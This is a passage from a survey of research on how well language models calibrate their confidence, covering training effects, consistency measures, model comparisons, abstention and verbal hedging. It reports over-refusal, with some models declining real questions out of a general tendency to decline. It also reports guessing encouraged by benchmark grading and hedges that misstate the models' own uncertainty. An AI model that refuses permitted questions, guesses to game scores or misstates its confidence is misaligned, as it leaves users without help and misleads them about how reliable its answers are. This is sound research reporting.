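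The last column shows the effect of label smoothing. Normally the model trains toward a probability of 1 for the next word in the example and 0 for every other word. With smoothing of 0.1, the target for the correct word is about 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over the vocabulary. Smoothing made the models less confident with almost no loss of accuracy. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that it helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model much more than versions with 1 or 3 billion parameters.

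### Examples, preferences and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, using the same loss as pretraining. Two studies by Huang and collaborators found overconfidence after supervised fine-tuning alone, while Xie and colleagues found that it greatly improved calibration. The overconfidence might be surprising if the loss favors accurate probabilities.

The difference probably comes from the training examples. Xie and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it further on material from the same seven tasks they used for testing, including examples of judging whether an answer was correct. Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. Minimizing the loss moves the model's probabilities toward those that match the training examples, which here resembled the test. A model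 tuned on general conversations can be calibrated on those conversations but overconfident on a multiple-choice exam, because the exam doesn't resemble its training examples.

Huang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning can also worsen calibration by making a model's internal representations of different prompts more alike. They cite a theorem that links this to larger calibration errors on unfamiliar material, but the theorem only gives an upper limit on the error. Less varied representations raise that limit, so the error could be larger but need not be.

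Reinforcement learning changes the objective itself. Take the two continuations that are correct 60% and 40% of the time, and suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1. If the model chooses the first with probability p, its average reward is

> 0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2 × p

In reinforcement learning, expected reward is highest when the model always chooses the likelier answer. Limits on how far each update can move the model slow its shift toward that policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, trains on pairs of answers and rewards the model for widening the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one. This objective doesn't tie an answer's probability to how often it is right.

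When Xie and colleagues trained their model with reinforcement learning or DPO on the same material, its confidence became less reliable. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated. Preference training therefore probably harms calibration more than supervised fine-tuning does, though Huang's results show that it is not the only cause of miscalibration.

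### Confident style, narrow preferences and guessing

One explanation is that language models learn to sound confident when they are trained on scores from reward models, which developers train on people's choices. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. This may explain confident wording better than the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters on a multiple-choice test. It can't explain overconfidence after supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward model.

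Another explanation is that preference training suppresses minority answers. If 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% another, the trained model may give the first nearly every time. Xiao and colleagues called this "preference collapse" in 2025 and blamed it for overconfidence. But some preference-trained models show almost no narrowing, so the severity must depend on the details of training.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models encourages guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is never worse than declining. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Most prominent benchmarks use this kind of grading, and developers select and train models to do well on them. *Evaluating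 large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) restates the argument.

Santosh Vempala, presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues in a talk, proposed taking points away for errors instead. If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess earns p − c × (1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

> p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

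This argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model could guess a birthday because a blank earns nothing, then correctly report that its guess has about one chance in 365 of being right. It would not be penalized for that report, because right-or-wrong grading ignores stated confidence. The argument is also theoretical and does not measure how strongly benchmarks influence training. Developers can resist the incentive to guess, as gpt-5-thinking-mini's many refusals on SimpleQA show. In long answers, the incentive depends on the scoring metric, and F1@K can also reward claims that are probably false.

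### The missing test on long answers

Almost all of the evidence on how instruction tuning changes calibration comes from questions with one short answer, and much of it from multiple-choice tests. In those tests, the probability a model assigns to an answer's letter directly measures its confidence in that answer. But in a biography, the probabilities of words also depend on style, so tuning could raise them just by making the style more uniform, without changing the model's confidence in any fact.

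Studies of how instruction tuning affects long answers have mostly measured errors. *FLAME* (2024), which compared base and tuned models on biographies, found that a base model wrote more accurate biographies when it could look things up, but that training a model on those biographies made its own answers less accurate. This is probably because the biographies contained facts the model had not learned, so training on them taught it to write such details whether or not it knew them. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found that most methods of matching the training examples to a model's existing knowledge increased the share of supported claims. The method with the highest share also produced a smaller number of supported claims and many more refusals.

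If ordinary tuning teaches a model to state facts it does not know, it might also make the model overconfident in those claims. Neither study appears to have measured confidence, so this is a guess.

Base models and their instruction-tuned versions are hard to compare fairly because base models don't reliably write biographies on request, and the two versions would make different claims. Müller and colleagues left base models out of their tests on long answers for a similar reason. Researchers could instead have both versions judge the same list of claims, with a few worked examples in the prompt for the base model. That would measure how tuning changes P(true), but not how it changes the probabilities the model assigns to its own writing or the consistency of that writing.

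### Narrower sampling and consistency

Consistency-based confidence depends on variation between repeated answers, which tuning can reduce. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it chose 42 78% of the time. They also asked base and tuned versions of three open models to choose among options with stated probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. The average distance between the requested and actual distributions, where 0 is a perfect match, was about 0.2 for each base model and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the tuned ones.

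OLMo 2's developers released a version of the model from each stage of training. The distance grew from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Further pretraining without instructions did not increase the distance for another model, Qwen2.5.

Jang and colleagues did not test factual confidence, but their findings suggest a risk. Guessing an unknown birthday is a little like picking a random number, so if tuning makes one guess much more likely, that guess will recur. Suppose a false claim appears in 60% of a base model's answers and a true one in 90%, and tuning raises these figures to 95% and 99%. The chance that the false claim appears in all ten fresh answers rises from under 1% to 60%. Most such false claims would then appear in all ten and get a confidence of 1, the same as most true ones.

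*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Liu had models answer each TruthfulQA question ten times and grouped similar answers together. All ten answers fell into one group for 28.5% of the questions with the tuned Qwen3-14B, but for only 1.0% with its base version. When confidence is measured by consistency, every answer to these questions gets the same score, so the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The share of such questions was much smaller for other tuned models, at 5.5% for a small Llama model, 1.0% for Mistral 7B and 0.5% for a version of Tülu 3.

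Liu's measure is not well suited to facts in long answers because it grouped answers by how many pairs of adjacent characters they shared, so two biographies that differed only in a birth date would count as the same. The paper's results on length also conflict. In a test with 50 questions, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group dropped from 32% to 8% as the maximum length rose from 40 to 200 tokens, but in another test with 200 questions, it was still 33.5% at 200 tokens. Liu also does not report whether consistency identified errors better in the base model.

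Some evidence also suggests that consistency still tracks accuracy after tuning. Müller and colleagues collected long answers from tuned models, with average lengths from 286 to 2,403 tokens by dataset, and found that only one of four measures, consistency of the final answer, tracked accuracy well. Their main summary statistic was again a correlation, which would be perfect even if accuracy were always half of confidence. Unlike a biography, each answer also led to a single result that a program could check.

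Tuned models still vary some of the details they invent. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, so a consistency check would have caught the error. Plain consistency also separated true claims from false ones fairly well in the biographies Bouchard and colleagues tested, all of which came from tuned models. Narrower sampling has therefore not made consistency checks useless, but without the same test on base models, nobody can tell how much better they would have worked before tuning.

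## How models differ in confidence behaviour

Instruction-tuned models also differ from one another, but changing the prompts, the checker or the confidence measure can affect a calibration score as much as changing the model. A fair comparison therefore has to hold all three constant.

### Size and family

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* compares the confidence behaviour of seven open models. The table shows their results on biographies, with confidence measured in two ways, by ratings from 0 to 10 and by consistency across repeated answers.

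| Model | ECE, rating | ECE, consistency | AUROC, rating | AUROC, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.268 | 0.100 | 0.711 | 0.831 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.732 | 0.825 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.445 | 0.137 | 0.650 | 0.819 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 0.153 | 0.123 | 0.708 | 0.798 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.415 | 0.109 | 0.642 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2 57B | 0.232 | 0.105 | 0.693 | 0.823 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.114 | 0.112 | 0.716 | 0.834 |

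Larger models gave much better calibrated ratings in all three families, while the ECE of consistency-based confidence hardly changed with model size. The families also differed much more in their ratings than in their consistency, especially among the small models.

According to the paper, this is because rating a claim requires a model to judge its own output, and larger models are better at that. This can only be part of the reason, because the AUROC of the ratings rose by just 0.02 from the smaller Llama model to the larger, which means the larger model was barely better at telling true claims from false ones.

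Higher accuracy could account for much of the rest. Llama 3 8B got about 48% of its claims right, so if its ECE of 0.268 came entirely from overconfidence, its average rating was about 0.75. A model that gave the same ratings but got 64% of its claims right would have an ECE of about 0.11 without being better at judging its claims. The LongFact results fit this explanation. Even the small models were mostly right on LongFact, and the ECE of the ratings was 0.035 for Llama 3 8B and 0.042 for the 70B version.

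Llama 3 8B compared the answers for all seven models to measure consistency, so the tested models did not have to judge anything themselves, and the comparison did not improve with model size. A larger model may also know more details than fit in one answer and include different ones each time, which gives true claims low consistency scores.

On WildHallucinations, the AUROC of consistency fell as model size increased, from 0.820 to 0.783 for Llama and from 0.825 to 0.777 for Qwen2. The AUROC of the ratings rose, and for the largest Llama and Qwen2 models it was higher than that of consistency on both WildHallucinations and LongFact. The best method for a small model may therefore not be the best for a large one.

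All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures say little about how well calibrated current models are.

### Newer commercial models

No published study appears to have compared the confidence of current commercial models claim by claim in long factual answers. Fan and colleagues compared error rates in long answers on HalluHard but did not measure confidence. Without search, the average error rate was 62% for Gemini 3 Pro, 77% for GLM-4.7 and 80% for Kimi K2.

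Companies often withhold token probabilities, which is one reason *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* tested only open models. Without token probabilities, researchers cannot calculate claim-conditioned probability or read P(true) directly, and without access to the model's activations they cannot train a probe. They can still use ratings and consistency, and they can estimate P(true) by asking the same true-or-false question many times, but this estimate is coarse. With 20 replies, a probability of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.07, and 0.99 would usually look the same as 0.999.

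Some comparisons measure confidence differently for different models. Abbasli and colleagues used a 14-step scale of stated confidence for GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in their claim-level method, but used token probabilities for three small open models. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the measure or from the models.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured stated confidence for all its models, though not on long answers. These are some of its results:

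| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 71% | 0.083 | 0.133 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.096 | 0.145 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Accuracy does not explain all of these differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right equally often, but Gemini's ECE was twice as high. Claude Opus 4.6 was only slightly more accurate than Opus 4.5 but had half its ECE. GPT-5 Nano shows that a small model need not be badly calibrated, although its figures cover 488 answers, while those for the Claude models cover 600. A human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models.

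The same model can be much worse calibrated on another test. GPT-5 mini had an ECE of 0.091 on *ConfidenceBench* but 0.181 on the mathematics problems in *When Words Fall Short* (2026). On those problems, its AUROC was only 0.64, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.58 and an ECE of 0.300.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. In the harder version of the test, which buried the relevant evidence, it stated at least 90% confidence in 118 of its 123 answers. Because these ratings were nearly identical, rescaling them would not help identify the wrong answers. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier version and mildly overconfident in the harder one.

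*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested a very different task, in which models named the author of a text and stated their confidence. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were underconfident, and only 0.3% and 0.4% of their answers, respectively, named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence. The figure was 3.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average but was right only 5% of the time.

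These results suggest that Claude models have recently been less prone to confident errors than some competitors, but the results do not show that this holds for biographies, where a model has to rate dozens of its own claims.

### Reasoning and the SALT tests

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Amit and colleagues ran the largest study of how this affects confidence in long answers, using SALT, their set of tasks with exact solutions. A unit of the model's answer counts as correct only if it matches the unit in the same position in the solution.

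| Task | What the model has to write | Units |
|---|---|---|
| DNA translation | The partner of each letter in a sequence (T for A, G for C) | 28,972 |
| Kronecker product | Every number in a matrix built from two smaller ones | 8,618 |
| First-order logic | Each variable whose truth value follows from the formulas | 8,410 |
| Word collection | All the colors or animals in a passage, for example, in order | 6,000 |
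| Code | The output of a Python function | 1,934 |
| Matrix multiplication | Every number in the product | 863 |

The evaluation covered 55 models, including 15 reasoning models. The tasks are harder than they look, with models on average getting only 38% of the units right in DNA translation and 68% in code. Each task counts equally in the overall scores, so the many DNA units do not dominate them.

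Amit and colleagues calculated confidence from token probabilities in eight ways. They also asked models for P(true) and for a numerical confidence, both for the whole answer and for each unit. Token probabilities gave better calibration and ranking than either kind of question. This may be partly because a matrix entry can be written in only one way, so none of the uncertainty is about phrasing, whereas in a biography much of it is.

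The effect of reasoning was tested by comparing pairs of models with the same architecture and size, such as the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3 4B, and by prompting ordinary models to think step by step. Reasoning raised precision and lowered ECE, but it also lowered AUROC, meaning that confidence was a poorer guide to which units were wrong.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper's main text reports that reasoning improved ECE by 61% and lowered AUROC by 23%, while an appendix gives median changes of about 16% and 5% for reasoning models. A model with an AUROC of 0.70 would fall to 0.54, barely above guessing, by the first figures and to about 0.67 by the second. The appendix also reports that telling reasoning models to think step by step did not raise precision further but increased the AUROC loss to about 12%.

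Greater accuracy seems to explain the improvement in calibration. In a statistical analysis that separated the effect of accuracy from other effects of reasoning, the gain in precision lowered ECE by about 0.10, while the remaining effect of reasoning raised it by 0.005 (95% confidence interval −0.026 to 0.049). Reasoning models were therefore no better calibrated than expected for ordinary models with the same accuracy. In a related test, the ECE of nine reasoning models was on average 0.039 higher than their accuracy predicted, a difference just short of statistical significance.

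Both analyses assume a linear relationship between ECE and precision, but the paper's data contradict this. ECE fell as precision rose among models that got less than 60% of the units right, but rose with precision among more accurate models. The conclusion that reasoning has no separate effect on calibration is therefore tentative.

Reasoning could make a model's confidence less reliable for ranking correct answers above wrong ones in two ways. If the model reaches an answer while reasoning, it may copy that answer out with high probability whether or not it is right. Reasoning may also remove mainly low-confidence errors, leaving those that could never be identified from the model's confidence.

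Ranking was poor for single units even without reasoning, because the scores of right and wrong units overlapped heavily in all the models. Ranking whole lines instead helped a little in DNA translation and much more in word collection. A user could often tell which line to check, but not which number in it.

### Does SALT apply to factual answers?

Every SALT answer can be worked out from the prompt, while a biography depends on knowledge of the world. Reasoning cannot supply a birthday that the model never learned, so both the gain in accuracy and the loss in ranking could be smaller for facts.

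Amit and colleagues checked whether the confidence measures that did best on SALT also did best on two other tests. For whole lines, the SALT results agreed fairly well with those on AIME, a mathematics competition (correlations of 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE). They agreed only weakly with those on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects and draws more on knowledge.

Bouchard and colleagues found some contrary evidence in their test on biographies. Token probabilities predicted accuracy poorly for the two Gemini models, which reason before answering, but consistency across repeated answers still predicted accuracy. SALT did not test consistency. Reasoning may therefore make token probabilities less useful for judging factual claims without making consistency less useful.

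Evidence is mixed on whether training for reasoning improves the calibration of stated confidence. Abbasli and colleagues suggest that it does, citing DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. But GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and it had the highest ECE of their six models, 0.310, when they rated answers to TriviaQA after thinking step by step. DeepSeek-R1's ECE was 0.047, about the same as the small Mistral model's 0.042. On *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's ECE was between 0.067 and 0.078 at its low, standard and high settings, a range no larger than the variation between runs.

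### Early and late claims

Confidence also changes over the course of an answer. Ratings and P(true) decline toward the end, while consistency-based confidence is lowest in the middle. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* contrasts the decline with earlier work on token probabilities, in which models became more confident as they wrote.

Accuracy tends to fall as a text goes on. In GPT-4o's biographies, Zhao and colleagues found that 97% of the claims in the first sentence were correct, compared with 91% in the rest. Ratings and P(true) also fall, so they at least change in the right direction. Consistency rises again after the middle, so it may overstate the accuracy of the closing sentences.

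Token probabilities can become badly calibrated late in an answer. In SALT, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the plain average probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end. A single threshold for the whole answer would therefore accept too many errors near the end.

Some of the decline in SALT's accuracy is due to the scoring. If a model leaves out one unit, every later unit is out of place, and most count as wrong even if the model copied them correctly. Realigning the answers with the solutions raised precision, most noticeably in logic. Biographies do not have this problem, because a checker judges each claim wherever it appears.

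### Whether one error causes another

In SALT, a unit was much more likely to be wrong if earlier units were wrong. When 15% of the preceding units were wrong, the next was right only about half the time. This could be simply because some problems are harder than others, so Amit and colleagues ran an experiment on DNA translation, where the correct value of a unit never depends on the model's earlier output.

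Researchers changed some units in a model's partly written answer, either replacing correct ones with random errors or correcting wrong ones. The model then wrote the next unit again, and they compared the result with what it wrote after the original text. The data covered about 51,000 cases, including 4,910 with unaltered text. On average, inserting errors lowered the chance of a correct next unit by 23 percentage points, and correcting errors raised it by 12.

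The share of correct units in the whole preceding answer had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten units. Errors therefore caused further errors, and correcting only the most recent ones would not remove most of this effect.

Answer length appears to have a substantial effect in Amit and colleagues' estimates. When all earlier units were correct, a unit had a 92% chance of being correct near the start of an answer but only about 23% at the greatest length. They nevertheless consider length a smaller influence, because most of its effect occurs within about the first 67 units. The estimates come from a statistical model, since the experiment did not vary length independently of other factors.

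Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on biographies and found that errors hardly spread. They changed facts in the first sentence, for example giving Harrison Ford's birth date as July 14, 1943 instead of July 13, 1942, and had GPT-4o continue the text.

| Part of the biography | Correct, original opening | Correct, altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
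| Everything after the first | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The altered opening lowered the accuracy of the text so far by 14 points. At the average rate in the DNA experiment, the accuracy of the next sentence would have fallen by about 6 points, but it fell by only half a point. In unaltered biographies, a false claim made the next one slightly more likely to be false (a correlation of about 0.1), with no clear effect on the claims after that.

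The difference probably comes from the tasks. A model copying a long sequence may use its own output to keep its place, so random errors would make it get lost. A wrong birth date should not make a model more likely to get Ford's films wrong. The experiment's example was only a date, though, and an error about someone's identity or profession could do more harm because many later claims depend on it.

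Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline in precision in longer biographies to the model running out of facts it can recall reliably. They asked GPT-4o for a section on a person's career after a 100- to 400-word section on early life. Precision stayed between 92.3% and 92.5% regardless of the earlier section's length. But it was 2 to 3 points lower when they asked for 400 words on one topic instead of 200 words on each of two. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two.

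These biographies all came from GPT-4o, so weaker models may behave differently. The results suggest that readers need not discard the rest of a biography because of one wrong date, but that long passages on narrow topics deserve extra checking.

### Abstention and length

Models also differ in how much they choose to write, and this alone can change their error rates. Suppose two models know exactly the same things about a minor composer. Each could give 20 details that have a 95% chance of being right, and 20 more that have a 40% chance. The brief model writes only the 20 likely details, and the thorough model writes all 40. Over many such biographies, the averages would be:

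| | Brief model | Thorough model |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 19 | 27 |
| False claims | 1 | 13 |
| Share of claims that are false | 5% | 32.5% |
| F1@32 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| ECE, if confidence equals the real chance | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The thorough model's error rate is more than six times the brief model's, although the two have equal knowledge and are both perfectly calibrated. The thorough model's AUROC is higher because most of its errors are among the claims it gave a confidence of 0.4. The brief model omits those claims and gives every claim it makes a confidence of 0.95. Deleting every claim with a confidence below 0.9 from the thorough model's biography would make the two biographies equally accurate.

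A model can get a lower AUROC for leaving out its doubtful claims. When models write different amounts, one way to compare their confidence is to have them all judge the same list of claims.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave acceptable descriptions of 38.8% of subjects. Llama gave wrong descriptions of 30.0% and Gemma of 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma less than 3%. Llama may know more than Gemma, since it might have answered some of the declined questions correctly.

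Declining often has a drawback. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions in the same test. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about concepts that do not exist, models that often declined these questions also tended to decline questions about real concepts. This suggests that their refusals partly reflected a general tendency to decline rather than an ability to recognize invented terms.

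The wording of the question also matters. The models in *PhantomBench* accepted an invented concept as real 16% of the time when asked whether it existed, but 33% when asked what it meant. A request for a biography resembles the second question because it presupposes that there is something to tell.

Reasoning makes some models abstain more often and others less. On Fan and colleagues' short questions about obscure facts, GPT-5.2 declined to answer more often with reasoning than without it, while the DeepSeek models declined less often.

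A very small model can have a low hallucination rate if it declines to answer often enough. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience, at 1%.

Companies can change these habits quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Anthropic's models led because of their low hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's models owed their positions to accuracy. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, so it gave wrong answers to about 40% of the questions. On the current version, Gemini 4 Carbon gives wrong answers to about 5% and has about 59% accuracy. The questions have changed somewhat, but most of the improvement must come from declining to answer,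 because accuracy rose far less than errors fell.

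## Confidence expressed in the wording of the answer

A model can hedge instead of declining to answer or stating a claim flatly. It can write that Kalai was "probably" born in July, or that it is not sure when Kalai finished the PhD. People who read a biography written by a chatbot don't normally see token probabilities or consistency scores, so they have to judge the chatbot's confidence from phrases like these.

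A hedge is faithful if it matches the model's measured confidence in the claim, calibrated if it matches how often claims with that hedge are true, and understood if readers interpret it as intended. None of these properties guarantees the others. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to write "probably" when a claim has a 70% chance of being true. The table describes three invented chatbots, each with only one of the properties.

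| Hedges are | Measured confidence in "probably" claims | Share of them that are true | Chance that readers assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful only | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Calibrated only | 95% | 70% | 50% |
| Understood only | 95% | 40% | 70% |

A chatbot's wording can faithfully reflect its confidence even when that confidence is far too high and readers take "probably" to mean "almost certainly". Its wording can also be calibrated by chance. For example, a chatbot may write "probably" out of habit, even for claims with a measured confidence of 95%, and 70% of all the claims it marks this way may happen to be true. Finally, readers can know exactly what the company behind a chatbot means by "probably" even when the chatbot uses the word for claims it doesn't fit.

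Readers deciding whether to rely on a claim need hedges that are calibrated and that they understand. Faithfulness, the match between the wording and the model's measured confidence, matters because that confidence often contains some information about which claims are wrong. Readers don't get that information when every claim is worded with the same certainty.

### A definition based on the reader

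In 2022, Mielke and colleagues introduced the term "linguistic calibration" for single-claim answers in which a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" matches the chance that the claim is correct. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to long answers, which have no single confidence level to match. It judges an answer by the predictions readers can make from it.

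In their definition, someone reads a text z and later faces a related question x. The reader's forecast, f(x, z), gives a probability to each possible answer. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the forecasts are calibrated. In the form that their experiments measure, this means that for every β between 0 and 1,

> Pr(the reader's top answer is right, given that the reader gives it a probability of β) = β

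Band and colleagues give the example of a doctor reading a machine-written case note that gives condition A a 60% chance and mentions B and C as alternatives. If the doctor takes such figures at face value, the model is calibrated for that doctor when condition A is correct in 60% of such cases. The same note could mislead a patient who reads it as a firm diagnosis, so a model can be calibrated for one reader but not for another.

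This definition tests two of the properties, calibrated and understood, together. It does not require faithfulness, because it does not refer to the model's own confidence. A model can also meet it without writing anything informative, just as a forecaster who always gives the average chance of rain is well calibrated.

### Training on a reader's forecasts

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to put a kind of consistency-based confidence into words. They had the model write many paragraphs in response to the same prompt. A stronger language model then summarized these in one paragraph, with the confidence expressed in each claim based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs identified a band as Alt-J and 5% as Blur, the summary would express high confidence in Alt-J. The researchers then trained Llama on these summaries.

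The next step was reinforcement learning. The researchers took questions from TriviaQA and turned each into a request for a paragraph on the subject. A simulated reader then used the model's paragraph to forecast the answer to the original question. Human readers would have been too expensive at this stage, so one small model listed the possible answers in the paragraph and another gave each a probability. Apart from some technical corrections, the reward was

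> ln(probability that the reader gave to the correct answer)

One of the paper's test questions is what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns (the silencer). The trained model gave a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. A reader who copied these figures would get a reward of ln 0.25, or −1.39. A comparison model trained only for accuracy answered without hedging that Maxim invented the Maxim machine gun. A reader of that answer who gave the silencer a 1% chance would get −4.61.

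The average reward is highest when the forecast matches the true probabilities, just as the average pretraining loss is lowest when the model's predictions match them. The reward also favors informative text, because a paragraph that separates likely answers from unlikely ones gets a higher reward than one that hedges them all equally.

The researchers tested the models on new trivia questions with human readers and told the readers to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. They also had the models write biographies of 500 people, although none of the training involved biographies. Claude 2 split the biographies into claims, checked each claim against Wikipedia and converted the hedges into probabilities.

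| Training | Accuracy, trivia | ECE, trivia | Accuracy, biographies | ECE, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy only | 59.6% | 0.404 | 39.9% | 0.601 |
| Summaries with stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.163 | 44.5% | 0.301 |
| Summaries, then reinforcement learning | 60.1% | 0.116 | 46.8% | 0.266 |

The accuracy-trained model's ECE was easy to improve on. Its text contained no stated doubts, so the test treated its claims as certain and its ECE equaled its error rate. Almost any hedging would have lowered that ECE, even attaching "60% likely" to every trivia answer. Band and colleagues therefore also plotted accuracy against confidence. Their model used a wide range of confidence levels, and on trivia its accuracy was close to the stated confidence across that range, which a constant hedge could not achieve.

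On biographies, the model was still badly calibrated. Only 47% of its claims were correct, while its average confidence was about 73% if all of its ECE came from overconfidence. Band and colleagues attribute some of the gain in accuracy to vaguer claims. In a biography of the South African racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model was uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland but "certain" that he had a profound impact on Formula One. Several of the paper's other examples also end by expressing certainty about a similarly vague claim.

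When GPT-4 wrote biographies without hedging, 71.8% of its claims were correct, and its ECE was 0.282. The much weaker Llama model therefore had a slightly lower ECE, although most people who wanted to learn about Byrne would be better off with GPT-4. Asking GPT-4 to state its uncertainty lowered its ECE to 0.210 without any training.

### Do hedges match the model's confidence?

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, tested faithfulness on short questions. They define the decisiveness of a claim as the probability that someone would give it on the basis of the wording alone. They measure confidence by asking the model the same question 20 more times and subtracting the share of contradictory answers from 1. An answer's score is

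> faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over its claims

Suppose a model states flatly that someone was born in 1961, but 8 of the 20 new answers give another year. Decisiveness is 1 and confidence is 0.6, so faithfulness is 0.6. If the model had written "probably 1961" and readers took that as a 70% chance, faithfulness would be 0.9.

A plain average of these scores would favor models that are usually confident, because few of their answers need hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and gave each group equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5.

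Five models from the GPT and Gemini families answered questions about often obscure subjects (PopQA) and questions from real users (Natural Questions). Without special instructions, none of them hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the models were told to hedge if uncertain, Gemini Ultra got the best score, 0.70 on PopQA, but only 0.59 on Natural Questions. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's score on PopQA from 0.58 to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's from 0.70 to 0.53. The models hedged more when prompted, but their hedges often didn't match how uncertain they were.

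These were the leading models of early 2024, so the scores don't show how faithful current models are. The method would also need changes for long answers, because it lowers its confidence estimate only when another answer contradicts the claim. A detail invented in one biography and missing from the others would count as faithful if stated without hedging.

*MetaFaith* (2025) uses this kind of test in a wider study of models and prompting strategies. It adds a rank correlation between confidence and decisiveness, so a model that hedges in the right places but too weakly can still score well. It also compares the models' confidence with their accuracy, separately from the wording. This helps in deciding what to fix, because better wording can't help much if the underlying confidence is uninformative.

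The confidence a model expresses in its wording can differ from the rating it gives on request. It may state a claim without hedging in a biography, yet rate the same claim at 60% when asked.

### Marking doubt inside long answers

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, trained models to express uncertainty about individual facts rather than state them incorrectly. Their method uses GPT-4o to split a model's own answers into claims and check them. It then rewrites some of the false claims as admissions of uncertainty, so that a wrong birth date becomes "I am not sure when [a person] was born", and reassembles the text. The researchers trained the model on these revised answers, then used DPO to discourage misplaced doubt by teaching it to prefer the revised answer to the original, and the original to a version that expressed doubt about true claims.

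Unlike "probably", an admission of this kind identifies the missing fact without giving readers a date to check, and it cannot express degrees of confidence. Yang and colleagues chose this form because they consider it easier for people to interpret than a percentage.

The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Mistral 7B. "False" and "true" refer only to claims that the model stated as facts.

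| Prompts | False, before | False, after | True, before | True, after | Marked as uncertain, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 27.9 | 6.5 | 17.7 | 12.3 | 6.3 |
| WildHallucinations | 8.3 | 3.5 | 20.8 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| LongFact | 4.6 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 21.8 | 5.4 |

For biographies, this is a good trade, because it removes about four false claims for every true one lost. On LongFact, where the model had made few errors, the answers lost 6.6 true claims and only 2.5 false ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the training preserves the amount of information, but that is only roughly true of the total number of claims on LongFact, which includes admissions of doubt.

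Even after training, about 35% of the claims that Mistral stated without a hedge in biographies were false. On LongFact, the figure was about 9%.

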